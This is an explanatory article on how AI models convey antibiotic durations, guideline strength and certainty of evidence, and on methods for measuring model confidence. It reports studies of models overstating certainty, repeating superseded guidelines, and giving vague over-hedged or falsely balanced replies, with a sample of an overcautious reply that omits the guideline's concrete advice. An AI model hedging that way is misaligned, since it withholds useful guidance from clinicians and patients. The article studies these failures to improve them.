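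No panel has recommended "6 weeks to 6 months", the range a model would need to cover every row. Not all the rows represent current disagreements, since the 2025 consensus statement replaces the 2018 one from the same body. DATIPO, which appeared between them, probably explains much of the change. Harrabi and colleagues report that among its patients who kept their implant, treatment failed in 30.7% of those treated for 6 weeks and 14.5% of those treated for 12. The difference was not significant in patients whose implant had been replaced, according to *Antimicrobial treatment of patients with a periprosthetic joint infection*.

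For an infected knee, the 2013 American guidance recommends treatment twice as long as the European guidance does. Some experts think many patients need less than 12 weeks, partly because a trial of 63 patients found similar cure rates with 8 weeks and with longer treatment. Harrabi and colleagues consider 12 weeks the safest reference for now, but leave open whether 8 or 10 would be enough. A reply could lead with 12 weeks, attribute it to the 2025 European and international statements, and mention that specialists still dispute whether some patients could stop sooner.

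A model should also check whether a dispute is about duration. The IDSA declined to endorse the 2025 pneumonia guideline, but Deresinski (2025), in *Community-Acquired Pneumonia Guidelines*, attributes this to a disagreement about antibiotics for patients who test positive for a virus. A model would therefore be wrong to cite the missing endorsement as evidence that the two societies disagree about the 3-day minimum.

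### Why a guideline range is not a confidence interval

A reader with some statistics may mistake a guideline's "5 to 7 days" for a confidence interval. A confidence interval describes the error in an estimate of some true value. BALANCE's interval, from −4.0 to 0.8, is for a difference in death rates and doesn't show the best number of days. A guideline range is a set of options that a panel accepts. It has no confidence level, and there may be no single true duration for it to contain. Coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, therefore has no meaning for a guideline range, though it does for an interval that a model generates around its own answer.

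The ends of a guideline range may also depend on which durations trials tested. For example, a range may end at 7 days because no trial tested 8. Trial designers often have little earlier evidence when they choose durations, and they tend to pick round numbers such as 7 and 14 days.

The midpoint of a guideline range may suit no patient, although the midpoint of a confidence interval is often the best single estimate. For the 2013 joint guideline, the midpoint would be four and a half months, which is too long for a hip and too short for a knee. If the range is really a minimum with a stopping rule, using the midpoint replaces the rule with an arbitrary date. Even in a DURATIONS trial, which produces a confidence interval in days, the statisticians recommend a duration above the interval's upper end because they consider undertreatment the worse error.

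The upper end of a guideline range is not always the cautious choice, though many people would call it that. A DURATIONS interval estimates the shortest course that works well enough, so choosing a longer course guards against underestimating that minimum. In a guideline range, however, the panel has already accepted every length. Choosing the longest adds days of treatment that may help or harm, depending on the infection.

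### Treating too long and treating too short

The SOLARIO trial, published in September 2026, gives an idea of the side effects longer treatment can cause. Los Angeles Times' *One Week of Antibiotics Matched Four Weeks After Bone Infection Surgery* reports that the trial compared 7 days or less of antibiotics with 4 weeks or more in 500 adults after surgery for bone or joint infection. By the sixth week, 45.2% of the long-course patients had symptoms possibly caused by treatment, against 17.2% of the short-course patients. Patients knew which course they were on, which may have exaggerated the gap. Treatment failed in 14.1% of the long-course group and 11.1% of the short-course group, and the short course was non-inferior.

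All the patients in SOLARIO had a material in the wound that released antibiotic for at least four weeks, and the trial excluded people who kept an infected implant. The short course spared roughly 28 in a hundred patients possible side effects, with no clear reduction in cures. Among the DATIPO patients who kept their implant, halving the course led to about 16 more failures in a hundred. A rule such as "when in doubt, choose the longer course" would therefore prevent failures in these DATIPO patients but expose more SOLARIO patients to possible side effects for no clear benefit.

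SOLARIO also shows that patients' values help define an acceptable duration. Its margin of 10 percentage points came from a survey of patient advisers, most of whom said they would accept an 8 in 10 chance of cure instead of 9 in 10 to avoid four weeks of side effects. Someone who would not make that trade could still want the longer course given the same results.

Overtreatment can harm other people, because longer courses give bacteria more opportunity to become resistant, and an antibiotic may then fail for a later patient. Trials of individual patients are poorly suited to detecting this. *Antibiotic treatment for 7 days versus 14 days* pooled trials in bloodstream infection and found that patients on the shorter course spent less time in hospital, but found no significant difference in resistance, kidney injury, diarrhoea or rash. A model should therefore not promise a particular patient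 that a shorter course will cause fewer side effects unless trials in that infection support it.

Patients may also distrust a short course. Niari (2026) reports in *Why shorter antibiotic courses may be enough* that many Americans still believe they should take antibiotics for a week or longer. The doctor interviewed there nevertheless wants patients to finish their prescribed course. So if someone halfway through a 7-day prescription asks about duration, a model can say that shorter courses are acceptable for some patients, but it should direct the person to the prescriber before they stop.

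### Durations that models recommend

In *Assessing ChatGPT's theoretical knowledge and prescriptive accuracy in bacterial infections*, De Vito, Geremia and colleagues (2024) gave 24 clinical cases to ChatGPT-4, to a version of it supplied with guidelines and trials, and to eight infectious disease doctors. Reviewers who did not know the source of each answer judged whether the treatment was too short, adequate or too long. Both versions of ChatGPT, even the one with guidelines, tended to recommend longer treatment than necessary. ChatGPT-4 is now several generations old, so its error rate cannot be used to estimate that of current models.

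The explanation De Vito and colleagues suggest could still apply, since models learn from the published literature, and more of it describes older drugs and longer courses. CIDRAP's *Trial supports shorter antibiotic treatment for bloodstream infections* describes BALANCE as the latest in a series of trials supporting shorter treatment for common infections, so most older text predates the shift to shorter courses. Doctors also tend to prescribe longer courses. Liu, Linder and Kuti (2022), in *Antimicrobial Stewardship at Transitions of Care to Outpatient Settings*, note that many patients leave hospital with a longer prescription than they need.

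A later study also found that a model tended to recommend longer courses, but in that case the model was arguably right. Zellner, Tuburu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Antibiotic Therapies for Acute Periprosthetic Joint Infections with Implant Retention*, compared GPT-5's recommendations with those of a team of surgeons and microbiologists in Bonn for 100 invented patients with infected hips or knees whose implants were left in place. GPT-5 consistently recommended 12 weeks of antibiotics, while the team usually recommended 6, its hospital's standard. The study lists this as one of the main differences between them.

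The team based its standard on two papers that predate DATIPO, a 2017 retrospective review of 87 patients' records and a paper from 2020. GPT-5's 12 weeks matches the European and international statements of 2025, so the model would appear to overtreat when scored against the hospital's practice but would be correct when scored against those statements. A finding of "longer than recommended" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose recommendation the study used, and from which year.

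GPT-5 explained its 12-week duration only when the researchers asked, and then cited the 2013 American guideline among its sources. But 57 of the 100 patients had infected knees, for which that guideline's standard was about 6 months, so the single figure concealed a conflict between the model's sources. GPT-5's most frequent choice of tablet was linezolid, but it did not apply the 28-day limit in the drug's prescribing information. A total of 12 weeks may be right for the infection and still be unsafe with a particular drug, so a reply about duration has to cover both the infection and the drug.

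These two studies are weak evidence for a general bias towards long courses. Neither tested current models, and neither asked for a range, so they can't show whether a model would have reported one correctly.

### Answers from superseded guidelines

The recommendations in the pneumonia and joint examples both changed in 2025, and such changes are common. Of 172 questions that appeared in both the 2018 and 2025 editions of the international consensus on orthopaedic infection, 37 received a different recommendation in 2025. A model trained on text from both periods has learned both the old and the new recommendations.

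In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose outdated recommendations. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed between successive editions of guidelines from the same organisations. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and one of the other wrong answers only 2.9%. Its wrong answers were therefore usually recommendations that had once been correct, and a reader who looked one up could easily find an old document that seemed to confirm it.

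Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date where a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues think this is because new recommendations appear in fewer documents than established ones. If so, a model can be trained on a new guideline and still give the old recommendation. The models were also poor at identifying when recommendations changed. In one test, the researchers asked whether a statement agreed with the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right year in fewer than 4% of cases.

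Language models wrote the questions, which cover medicine broadly rather than just treatment durations. GPT-5 is also no longer among the strongest models. But the problem persists, since most of the models in Epstein's 2026 vaccine example, which included much newer ones, also gave a superseded rule.

Searching the literature does not reliably improve a model's accuracy. In a separate comparison, one search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. Guan and colleagues describe a case where the model retrieved the correct guideline along with conflicting documents, then answered wrongly. Epstein's models all answered correctly once they had the current rule, so developers can expect more from supplying the current edition and removing the old one than from an open search.

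A model writing freely can also blend two editions of a guideline, a problem that multiple-choice questions can't reveal. Suppose it combines the 3-day minimum from the 2025 pneumonia guideline with an older habit of 7 days and replies "3 to 7 days". Patients who have not met the conditions for stopping could then be treated for only 3 days, and patients for whom the current guideline suggests fewer than 5 days could be treated for 7, even though the range looks like an honest report of uncertainty. If the reply names the guideline and its year next to the duration, the reader can check whether both ends of the range come from the same edition.

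## Matching the wording to the strength of the evidence

A reply can give the right duration from the current guideline and still mislead by its choice of verb. "You should stop after 5 days" and "you could stop after 5 days" describe the same course, but only the first sounds like a rule. Guideline panels choose these words deliberately, so a model that paraphrases them freely can turn cautious advice into firm advice.

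### Separate words for advice and for findings

The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* gives guideline panels alternatives to "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones. A panel can word a strong recommendation as a command beginning with "do" or "don't", and a weak one as "clinicians might" or "we conditionally recommend". The handbook also tells panels to explain their terms, because readers can misinterpret any of them.

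NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, favours "offer" for strong recommendations, according to the *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis*. In everyday English an offer is optional, so a model could easily turn "offer treatment" into "treatment is an option" and understate the recommendation. Developers therefore need to know what each publisher means by the verbs in its recommendations.

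When a panel makes no recommendation, none of these phrases fits, and the reply should give the panel's reason. The handbook's example is adults with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disease. A transplant might cure them but carries a 33% risk of early death, while continued transfusions have an uncertain outlook. Patients are likely to react so differently to these options that a panel may consider talking to their doctor the only sensible thing to advise.

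All this wording conveys how firmly a panel advises an action. GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately, and *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) provides the wording for that. Its statements combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence. The table shows some of them for the effect of a treatment, X, on relapses.

| Certainty of evidence | If X has a moderate effect | If X has little or no effect |
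|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces relapses | X results in little to no difference in relapses |
| Moderate | X probably (or likely) reduces relapses | X probably results in little to no difference in relapses |
| Low | X may reduce relapses; the evidence suggests X reduces relapses | X may result in little to no difference in relapses |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on relapses | The same statement |

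Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has adopted wording that reflects the size of an effect, according to *There is life beyond the statistical significance*. The wording for a large effect is "a large reduction", and for a small but important one it is "reduces relapses slightly".

A writer needs absolute numbers to judge the size of an effect. Santesso and colleagues describe a treatment that lowers the risk of hip fracture by 16%. If 20 in 1,000 people would otherwise break a hip in a year, the treatment prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000, which most people would call a small effect. If 200 in 1,000 would otherwise break a hip, it prevents 32, which many would call moderate or large. A model that has retrieved only the 16% figure can't choose between "reduces slightly" and "reduces".

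The described size of an effect should also come from the best estimate, not the confidence interval. Suppose a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and 1 point is enough to matter to patients. The right statement is that the treatment "may increase quality of life", because the best estimate is above 1 point and the reviewers have already lowered the certainty rating for the wide interval. It would be a mistake to report "no effect" because the interval includes zero.

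Santesso and colleagues asked 110 people who produce or use systematic reviews for their views on draft statements. For low-certainty evidence, 52% rejected "likely", 50% rejected "appears", and 57% rejected "suggests". The researchers dropped "appears" and kept "likely" for moderate certainty. They kept "suggests" for low certainty, although they had planned to revise any statement that more than 40% rejected. Respondents worried that readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain", so the final wording says that the evidence is uncertain. Most respondents (72%) were specialists in review or guideline methods, so the survey can't show how patients understand these words.

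A reply about treatment often needs one verb for the advice and another for the finding, because the two can differ in strength. One of the handbook's examples is a patient on a blood thinner who is bleeding into the brain. A panel can strongly recommend treatment in this case even though the studies are weak. A faithful sentence would be "doctors should give plasma or vitamin K, which may limit the bleeding". Softening "should" would weaken urgent advice, and dropping "may" would overstate the findings.

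The word "suggest" needs particular care because it can mark either a weak recommendation ("we suggest") or low-certainty evidence ("the evidence suggests"). If a model writes "the guideline suggests" before every recommendation, as people often do in ordinary prose, readers can't tell the strong recommendations from the weak ones.

### Correct advice in words that are too firm

Certainty inflation means repeating a guideline's content correctly but in firmer words than its strength and evidence support. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*. They took all 59 statements from four European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy guidelines on follow-up after bowel cancer, follow-up after polyp removal, inherited cancer risk, and techniques for removing polyps. For each statement, they wrote a short clinical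 case and a question. In December 2025 they put each case to GPT-5.2 through its ordinary website, asking for "the most appropriate management approach" based on current guidelines.

Three specialists then scored each reply yes or no on two points, and the majority decided each score. The first, adherence, was whether the advice matched the guideline. The second was whether the wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. A reply failed on wording if, for example, it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation. Maida and colleagues call this second score calibration, but it measures the tone of individual replies, not how well stated confidence matches accuracy.

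| Statements | Number | Advice matched | Wording matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 54 (92%) | 44 (75%) |
| Strong recommendation | 44 | 40 (91%) | 38 (86%) |
| Weak recommendation | 15 | 14 (93%) | 5 (33%) |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 38 (93%) | 37 (90%) |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 16 (89%) | 8 (44%) |
| All, with an added instruction | 59 | 57 (97%) | 56 (95%) |

GPT-5.2 gave the right advice about equally often for strong and weak recommendations, but its wording matched the recommendation's strength for only a third of the weak ones. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this mismatch almost entirely.

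The subgroup counts contain a small error. The total number of suitably worded replies is 44, but the subgroups add up to 43 when split by strength and 45 when split by evidence. If each split has one miscounted reply, the pattern still holds, and GPT-5.2 suitably worded at most one of the eight statements that were both weak and based on low-quality evidence, compared with 12 or 13 of the 17 statements that had only one of these weaknesses. The wording was therefore least suitable where the panels had the most doubt. A model that used the same fairly firm tone throughout would produce the same pattern, so these counts don't show that GPT-5.2 became more assertive in those cases.

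Maida and colleagues then resubmitted every case with an added instruction to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to "calibrate the wording of your response accordingly". Replies with unsuitable wording fell from 15 to 3. The reported significance level (P < 0.001) is possible only if no reply got worse, so in the raters' judgement the instruction did not make any suitable wording too tentative. Adherence rose slightly, but the change could easily be due to chance.

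The gain is impressive but probably larger than users would see, because the instruction named exactly what the raters were scoring. GPT-5.2 could often match its wording to the grade when told to, but most users wouldn't know to ask. The raters also knew the grade of every statement, and one of them had helped to write the cases. They needed the grade to judge the match, but knowing that a recommendation was weak may have made them quicker to object to a firm verb. Their close agreement suggests that they applied the scoring rules consistently, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias.

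The study also tested just one model, since superseded, on one specialty. It collected one reply per case, so a second run might have given different wording. Only 15 of the recommendations were weak, so the 33% figure is imprecise. But the gap between strong and weak recommendations is too large to plausibly be due to sampling error.

### Caveats that would fit any drug

A reply should state the specific doubt, not just sound cautious. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*. Of the cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2019 and 2022, they chose the ten on which the Medicare insurance programme spent the most in 2022. The FDA's reviewers had recorded 38 uncertainties about the trials of these drugs. For nine of the ten, the reviewers questioned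 how well the results would apply to other patients. Other common problems were bias in measuring outcomes and trials without a comparison group.

The researchers asked four models how well each drug worked for its condition. On average the models mentioned 3 of the 38 uncertainties (8%), and the best, GPT-4, mentioned 4. When the researchers asked whether anything was uncertain about how well the drug worked, the average rose only to 6 (16%). Most models gave nearly the same general caveats for every drug.

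Asking about uncertainty therefore helped much less here than in the endoscopy study. The older models may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Maida and colleagues scored tone, which a model can often fix by replacing "should" with "could". Cherla and colleagues looked for particular facts, such as the lack of a comparison group, which a model has to know or look up. A model could score well on tone by writing "more research is needed" about every drug, even though this gives a patient no information about any particular one.

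The study is a conference abstract on ten drugs, and all four models are now old. A current system that searches the FDA's review documents might find far more of the 38 uncertainties. But the FDA had already published this information, so secrecy doesn't explain why it was missing from the replies.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

Inflation can also begin before a model gives any advice, when it summarises research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

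- It drops the limits on who or what the result covers. A trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood sugar over 26 weeks at two specific doses in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one group of patients reads as a general truth.
- It turns a description into advice. One study described its findings as support for the Mediterranean diet in people with heart disease, and a model wrote that the diet "should be considered".

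Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B. The increase for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not statistically significant.

For full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other specialists, so they may have overgeneralized less than other human writers would, such as university press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

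In the GRADE wording, the present-tense statement "X reduces relapses" is for high-certainty evidence. A model that changes "patients on X had fewer relapses" to "X reduces relapses" therefore goes from reporting one study to making the strongest statement on the scale, perhaps without any reviewer having rated the evidence.

But the evidence will sometimes justify a broader claim than the original text makes, and Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the text without checking whether the evidence supported them. The most serious change, from describing results to giving advice, was rare. With the plain request, it occurred in 1.5% to 3% of the summaries by the four older models for which they give a breakdown. Most of the broadening came from extending who or what the results covered or from changing the tense.

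Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with this instruction. The instruction in the endoscopy study named the two grades that the wording had to reflect. A specific instruction may work better than a general request for accuracy, but comparing these studies can't establish this because they used different models and tasks.

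### Overstated certainty with the right review at hand

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested agents, which are newer models that search the web and read pages before answering. They took questions from Cochrane reviews and compared each agent's conclusion with the review, fact by fact. The agents had instructions to describe the strengths and limitations of the evidence and to say when it was limited or of low quality.

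Some agents still got the certainty badly wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, was a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane reviewers had rated the certainty as low to very low and called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. Agents also wrongly described evidence of high or moderate certainty as low-certainty.

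To find out where such errors arose, the researchers read 20 records of the agents' work. In 18 of them, the agent made mistakes while combining the evidence. These included claiming that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", sometimes after the agent had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. Giving an agent the right document therefore doesn't guarantee that its answer will reflect the document's certainty rating. The sample is too small to estimate how often agents overstate certainty in this way, and the 18 include other mistakes, such as invented statistics.

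Jung and colleagues also tested OpenEvidence, the chatbot for doctors, and Google's AI search answers. About half of OpenEvidence's conclusions (50.8%) contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review, as did 56% to 59% of Google's. These figures seem worse than they are because the conclusions are long. Only 3% of OpenEvidence's individual facts contradicted the review. The figures cover every kind of contradiction, including getting the direction of an effect wrong. A language model did the scoring, after the researchers had checked it against doctors' judgements.

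Performance has improved since then. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both correct facts and complete coverage. The best score in the original test, which used a different set of reviews, was 0.337. The review authors' own conclusions scored 0.95 in the same scoring system, still far higher. A low score doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence, because an agent also loses points for leaving out relevant findings.

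### Doubt where the science is settled

An April 2026 audit in *BMJ Open* found that hedging can mislead too. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 replies as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic, HealthDay (2026) reports. The chatbots refused to answer only two questions, according to ScienceAlert.

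eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers in BMJ Open* reports that some of the problematic replies used hedging that created a "false balance" between scientific and non-scientific claims. Suppose someone asks whether a discredited cancer diet works, and the chatbot replies that some experts support it while others are doubtful. That reply sounds modest but overstates the evidence for the diet. A developer who added "may" everywhere to reduce certainty inflation would produce more replies like this.

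The audit can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked subjects where misinformation is common and wrote questions "designed to strain models toward misinformation or contraindicated advice", according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2026). They also ran the test in February 2025, so the models are nearly two years old. The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions, since the chatbots did better on closed questions than on open ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

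### One weak recommendation in three versions

The American Thoracic Society's 2025 advice on pneumonia, a conditional recommendation based on low-quality evidence, shows how individual words cause these faults. A hospital doctor might ask a model how long to treat a patient who meets the society's conditions for stopping at the 3-day minimum.

An example of an inflated reply is "Stop antibiotics on day 3. Short courses work as well as long ones." "Stop" signals a strong recommendation, and "work", without "may", signals high-certainty evidence. "On day 3" also turns the shortest acceptable course into a fixed end date, which is false precision. Each fault needs its own correction, since changing "stop" to "consider stopping" would fix the strength of the advice but leave the claim about the evidence too firm.

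A faithful reply might be: "For a stable patient whose pneumonia is not severe, the American Thoracic Society suggests fewer than 5 days of antibiotics, with a minimum of 3. A shorter course may work as well as a longer one, but the certainty of the evidence is low. Some doctors and patients will reasonably prefer a longer course." The word "suggests" conveys the strength of the recommendation, and "may" conveys the certainty of the evidence. The doctor learns from the last sentence what a conditional recommendation means in practice. The reply states the durations and conditions without hedging because what the society advised is not in doubt.

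An overcautious reply might read, "Shorter courses might possibly be an option in some patients, but the evidence is very uncertain, and treatment should be individualised." The word "very" lowers the stated certainty from low to very low. "Possibly" adds a second hedge to "might", and respondents in the GRADE survey warned that using too many qualifiers confuses readers. "Some" replaces the conditions that the society specified. A check that looked only for overly firm words would pass this reply, even though it omits the 3-day minimum and doesn't tell the doctor whether this patient qualifies for it.

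## Measuring how sure the model is of its own answer

A model can be correctly confident that the evidence for a treatment is weak. Suppose it replies that the American Thoracic Society suggests a minimum of 3 days of antibiotics for some pneumonia patients, and that the evidence is of low quality. The society published that advice, so 98% confidence in the reply would be reasonable, even though the trials leave a lot of doubt about the treatment. A model can also be unsure about a recommendation that large, careful trials support, for example because its training text included two editions of the guideline.

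A label such as "confidence: low" could mean that the evidence is weak or that the model is unsure of its answer. Maida and colleagues suggest output formats that separate the recommendation from the quality of its evidence. The model's confidence in its own answer should have another field. Software can copy the certainty of evidence from the panel's rating, but no panel has rated the model's answer, so developers have to estimate how likely it is to be right. They can ask the model for an estimate, read its token probabilities, compare repeated answers or use conformal prediction.

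### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method, called verbalised confidence, is to ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) first had the model answer a question and explain its choice. They then gave it the question and its answer again in a second prompt and asked only for a score. This method works with any chatbot, requires one short extra reply and gives a number that users can read directly.

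When asked to rate their confidence, some models give nearly the same number every time. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) found that nine models from 2024 or earlier typically rated themselves above 80, in multiples of five. GPT-3.5's median rating was 100, although it got about 40% of the questions wrong. Models may also use the scale differently, so a 90 from one isn't necessarily equivalent to a 90 from another.

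### Reading token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, software can read the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), pick out those for "A", "B", "C" and "D", and rescale them to add up to 1. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but the company that runs the model has to make them available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because these probabilities weren't available, and Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5 in *When Confidence Fails* (2026).

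Raw token probabilities are often too high. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-scores for the options by a number T before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose T by testing the model on questions with known answers. If a model puts 99% on one of two options, T = 3 lowers that to about 82%. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model's top answer doesn't change.

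Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is a phrase. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), Ren, Zhan and colleagues describe a model that wrote a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", as five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but the remaining tokens were almost certain to follow it. The average over all five was 0.754, which looks fairly confident, although the model was unsure at the only point where it was choosing between diagnoses.

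Small changes to the prompt can also affect how much probability a model puts on the answer letters. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tried several prompt endings on one model. With two of them, the model put practically all the probability on the answer letters, but with another it put only 26% there and the rest on other words.

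### Sampling several answers

Repeated sampling can reveal doubt that token probabilities miss. It takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times in separate conversations, at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "7 days" and "one week" form one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

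The result is called semantic entropy. Decision entropy, the measure used for the value dilemmas, is the same calculation with two options. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example of a very small model answering a non-medical question. The correct answer was B, but the model answered D with a token probability of practically 100%. Sampled five times, it then answered D, A, B, D and C, so the shares were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and H was 1.92. The maximum for four options is 2, so the model was close to guessing.

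The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* collected 15 answers to every question about an image and had the same model judge which ones were equivalent. Fifteen answers form 105 pairs, so grouping the answers can take more computation than generating them. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies the method to lists of possible diagnoses and flags a case for extra review when the entropy exceeds a set threshold.

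Sampling fails when a model keeps repeating the same error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares an answer only with other answers the same model might give, not with the facts. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all plausible, but a model that has learned to favour common conditions may answer "flu" nearly every time, and this consistency would be mistaken for confidence.

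*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured this weakness on questions about common misconceptions, again outside medicine. Semantic entropy had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.58. AUROC is the probability that a confidence score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

Sampling can also signal doubt where there is none. If a guideline allows 5 to 7 days and a model answers "5 days" five times and "7 days" five times, the entropy is 1 bit, although both answers are acceptable.

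### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. It needs a calibration set of questions that have known answers and resemble the questions the system will face in use.

For each of the N calibration questions, developers calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely. They choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage, and take as the threshold q

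the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the set includes every option whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than q.

With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, every option with a probability of at least 15% goes into the set. For a model that gives "7 days" 55%, "5 days" 40%, "10 days" 4% and "14 days" 1%, the set is {5 days, 7 days}. This means the method has failed to narrow the model's answer down to one option. The set looks like a guideline range, but the guideline may accept only one of the two durations.

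The calibration set can't be too small. With eight questions, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the threshold then becomes infinite, so the prediction set has to include every option.

The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, but a weak model needs large sets to meet it. Mariya tested two small open models on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language and settings. At 90% coverage, the better model's sets contained an average of 63% of the options in English. The weaker model's sets contained 89% of the options in Arabic, compared with the 90% needed when choosing options at random. About two-thirds of its sets included every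 option, which gives the user no information. Stronger models should produce smaller sets, because set size fell as accuracy rose.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If three-quarters of the questions were about common infections and the rest about rare ones, a system could reach 90% overall by covering 97% of the questions about common infections and 69% of those about rare ones. The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions, so it can fail when a guideline changes, until someone updates the answer key.

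### Calibration error and the Brier score

Researchers use two common scores to judge whether confidence matches accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The Brier score is the average of (c − o)² over individual answers, where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both scores.

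Suppose a model answers ten questions about how long a guideline recommends treatment should last. It states 90% confidence in five answers and 60% in the other five.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 10 points | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 2 of 5 (40%) | 20 points | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40) ÷ 10 = 0.225.

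Suppose another model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence every time. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is a perfect 0. A developer who looked only at ECE would choose this model, although it is less useful because its confidence can't help anyone pick out the four wrong answers. Its other two scores are worse than the first model's, with the Brier score rising slightly to 0.24 and the AUROC falling from 0.71 to 0.5.

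Similarly, in Mariya's study, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.24–0.49 to 0.035–0.068. But most of the weaker model's confidence values ended up close to the accuracy of random guessing. Its AUROC was at most 0.60, so its confidence was still a poor guide to which answers to check.

ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A model that always states 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10 and makes no errors. This contradicts Boie and colleagues' claim that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions.

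Brier scores come in two versions that can't be compared directly. The one in the example runs from 0 to 1. Mariya uses a version that adds up the squared errors for all the options and runs from 0 to 2, so spreading confidence evenly over four options scores 0.75.

### Results on medical exam questions

Boie and colleagues tested stated confidence on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. MedMCQA is a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. The table gives averages across specialties.

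| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
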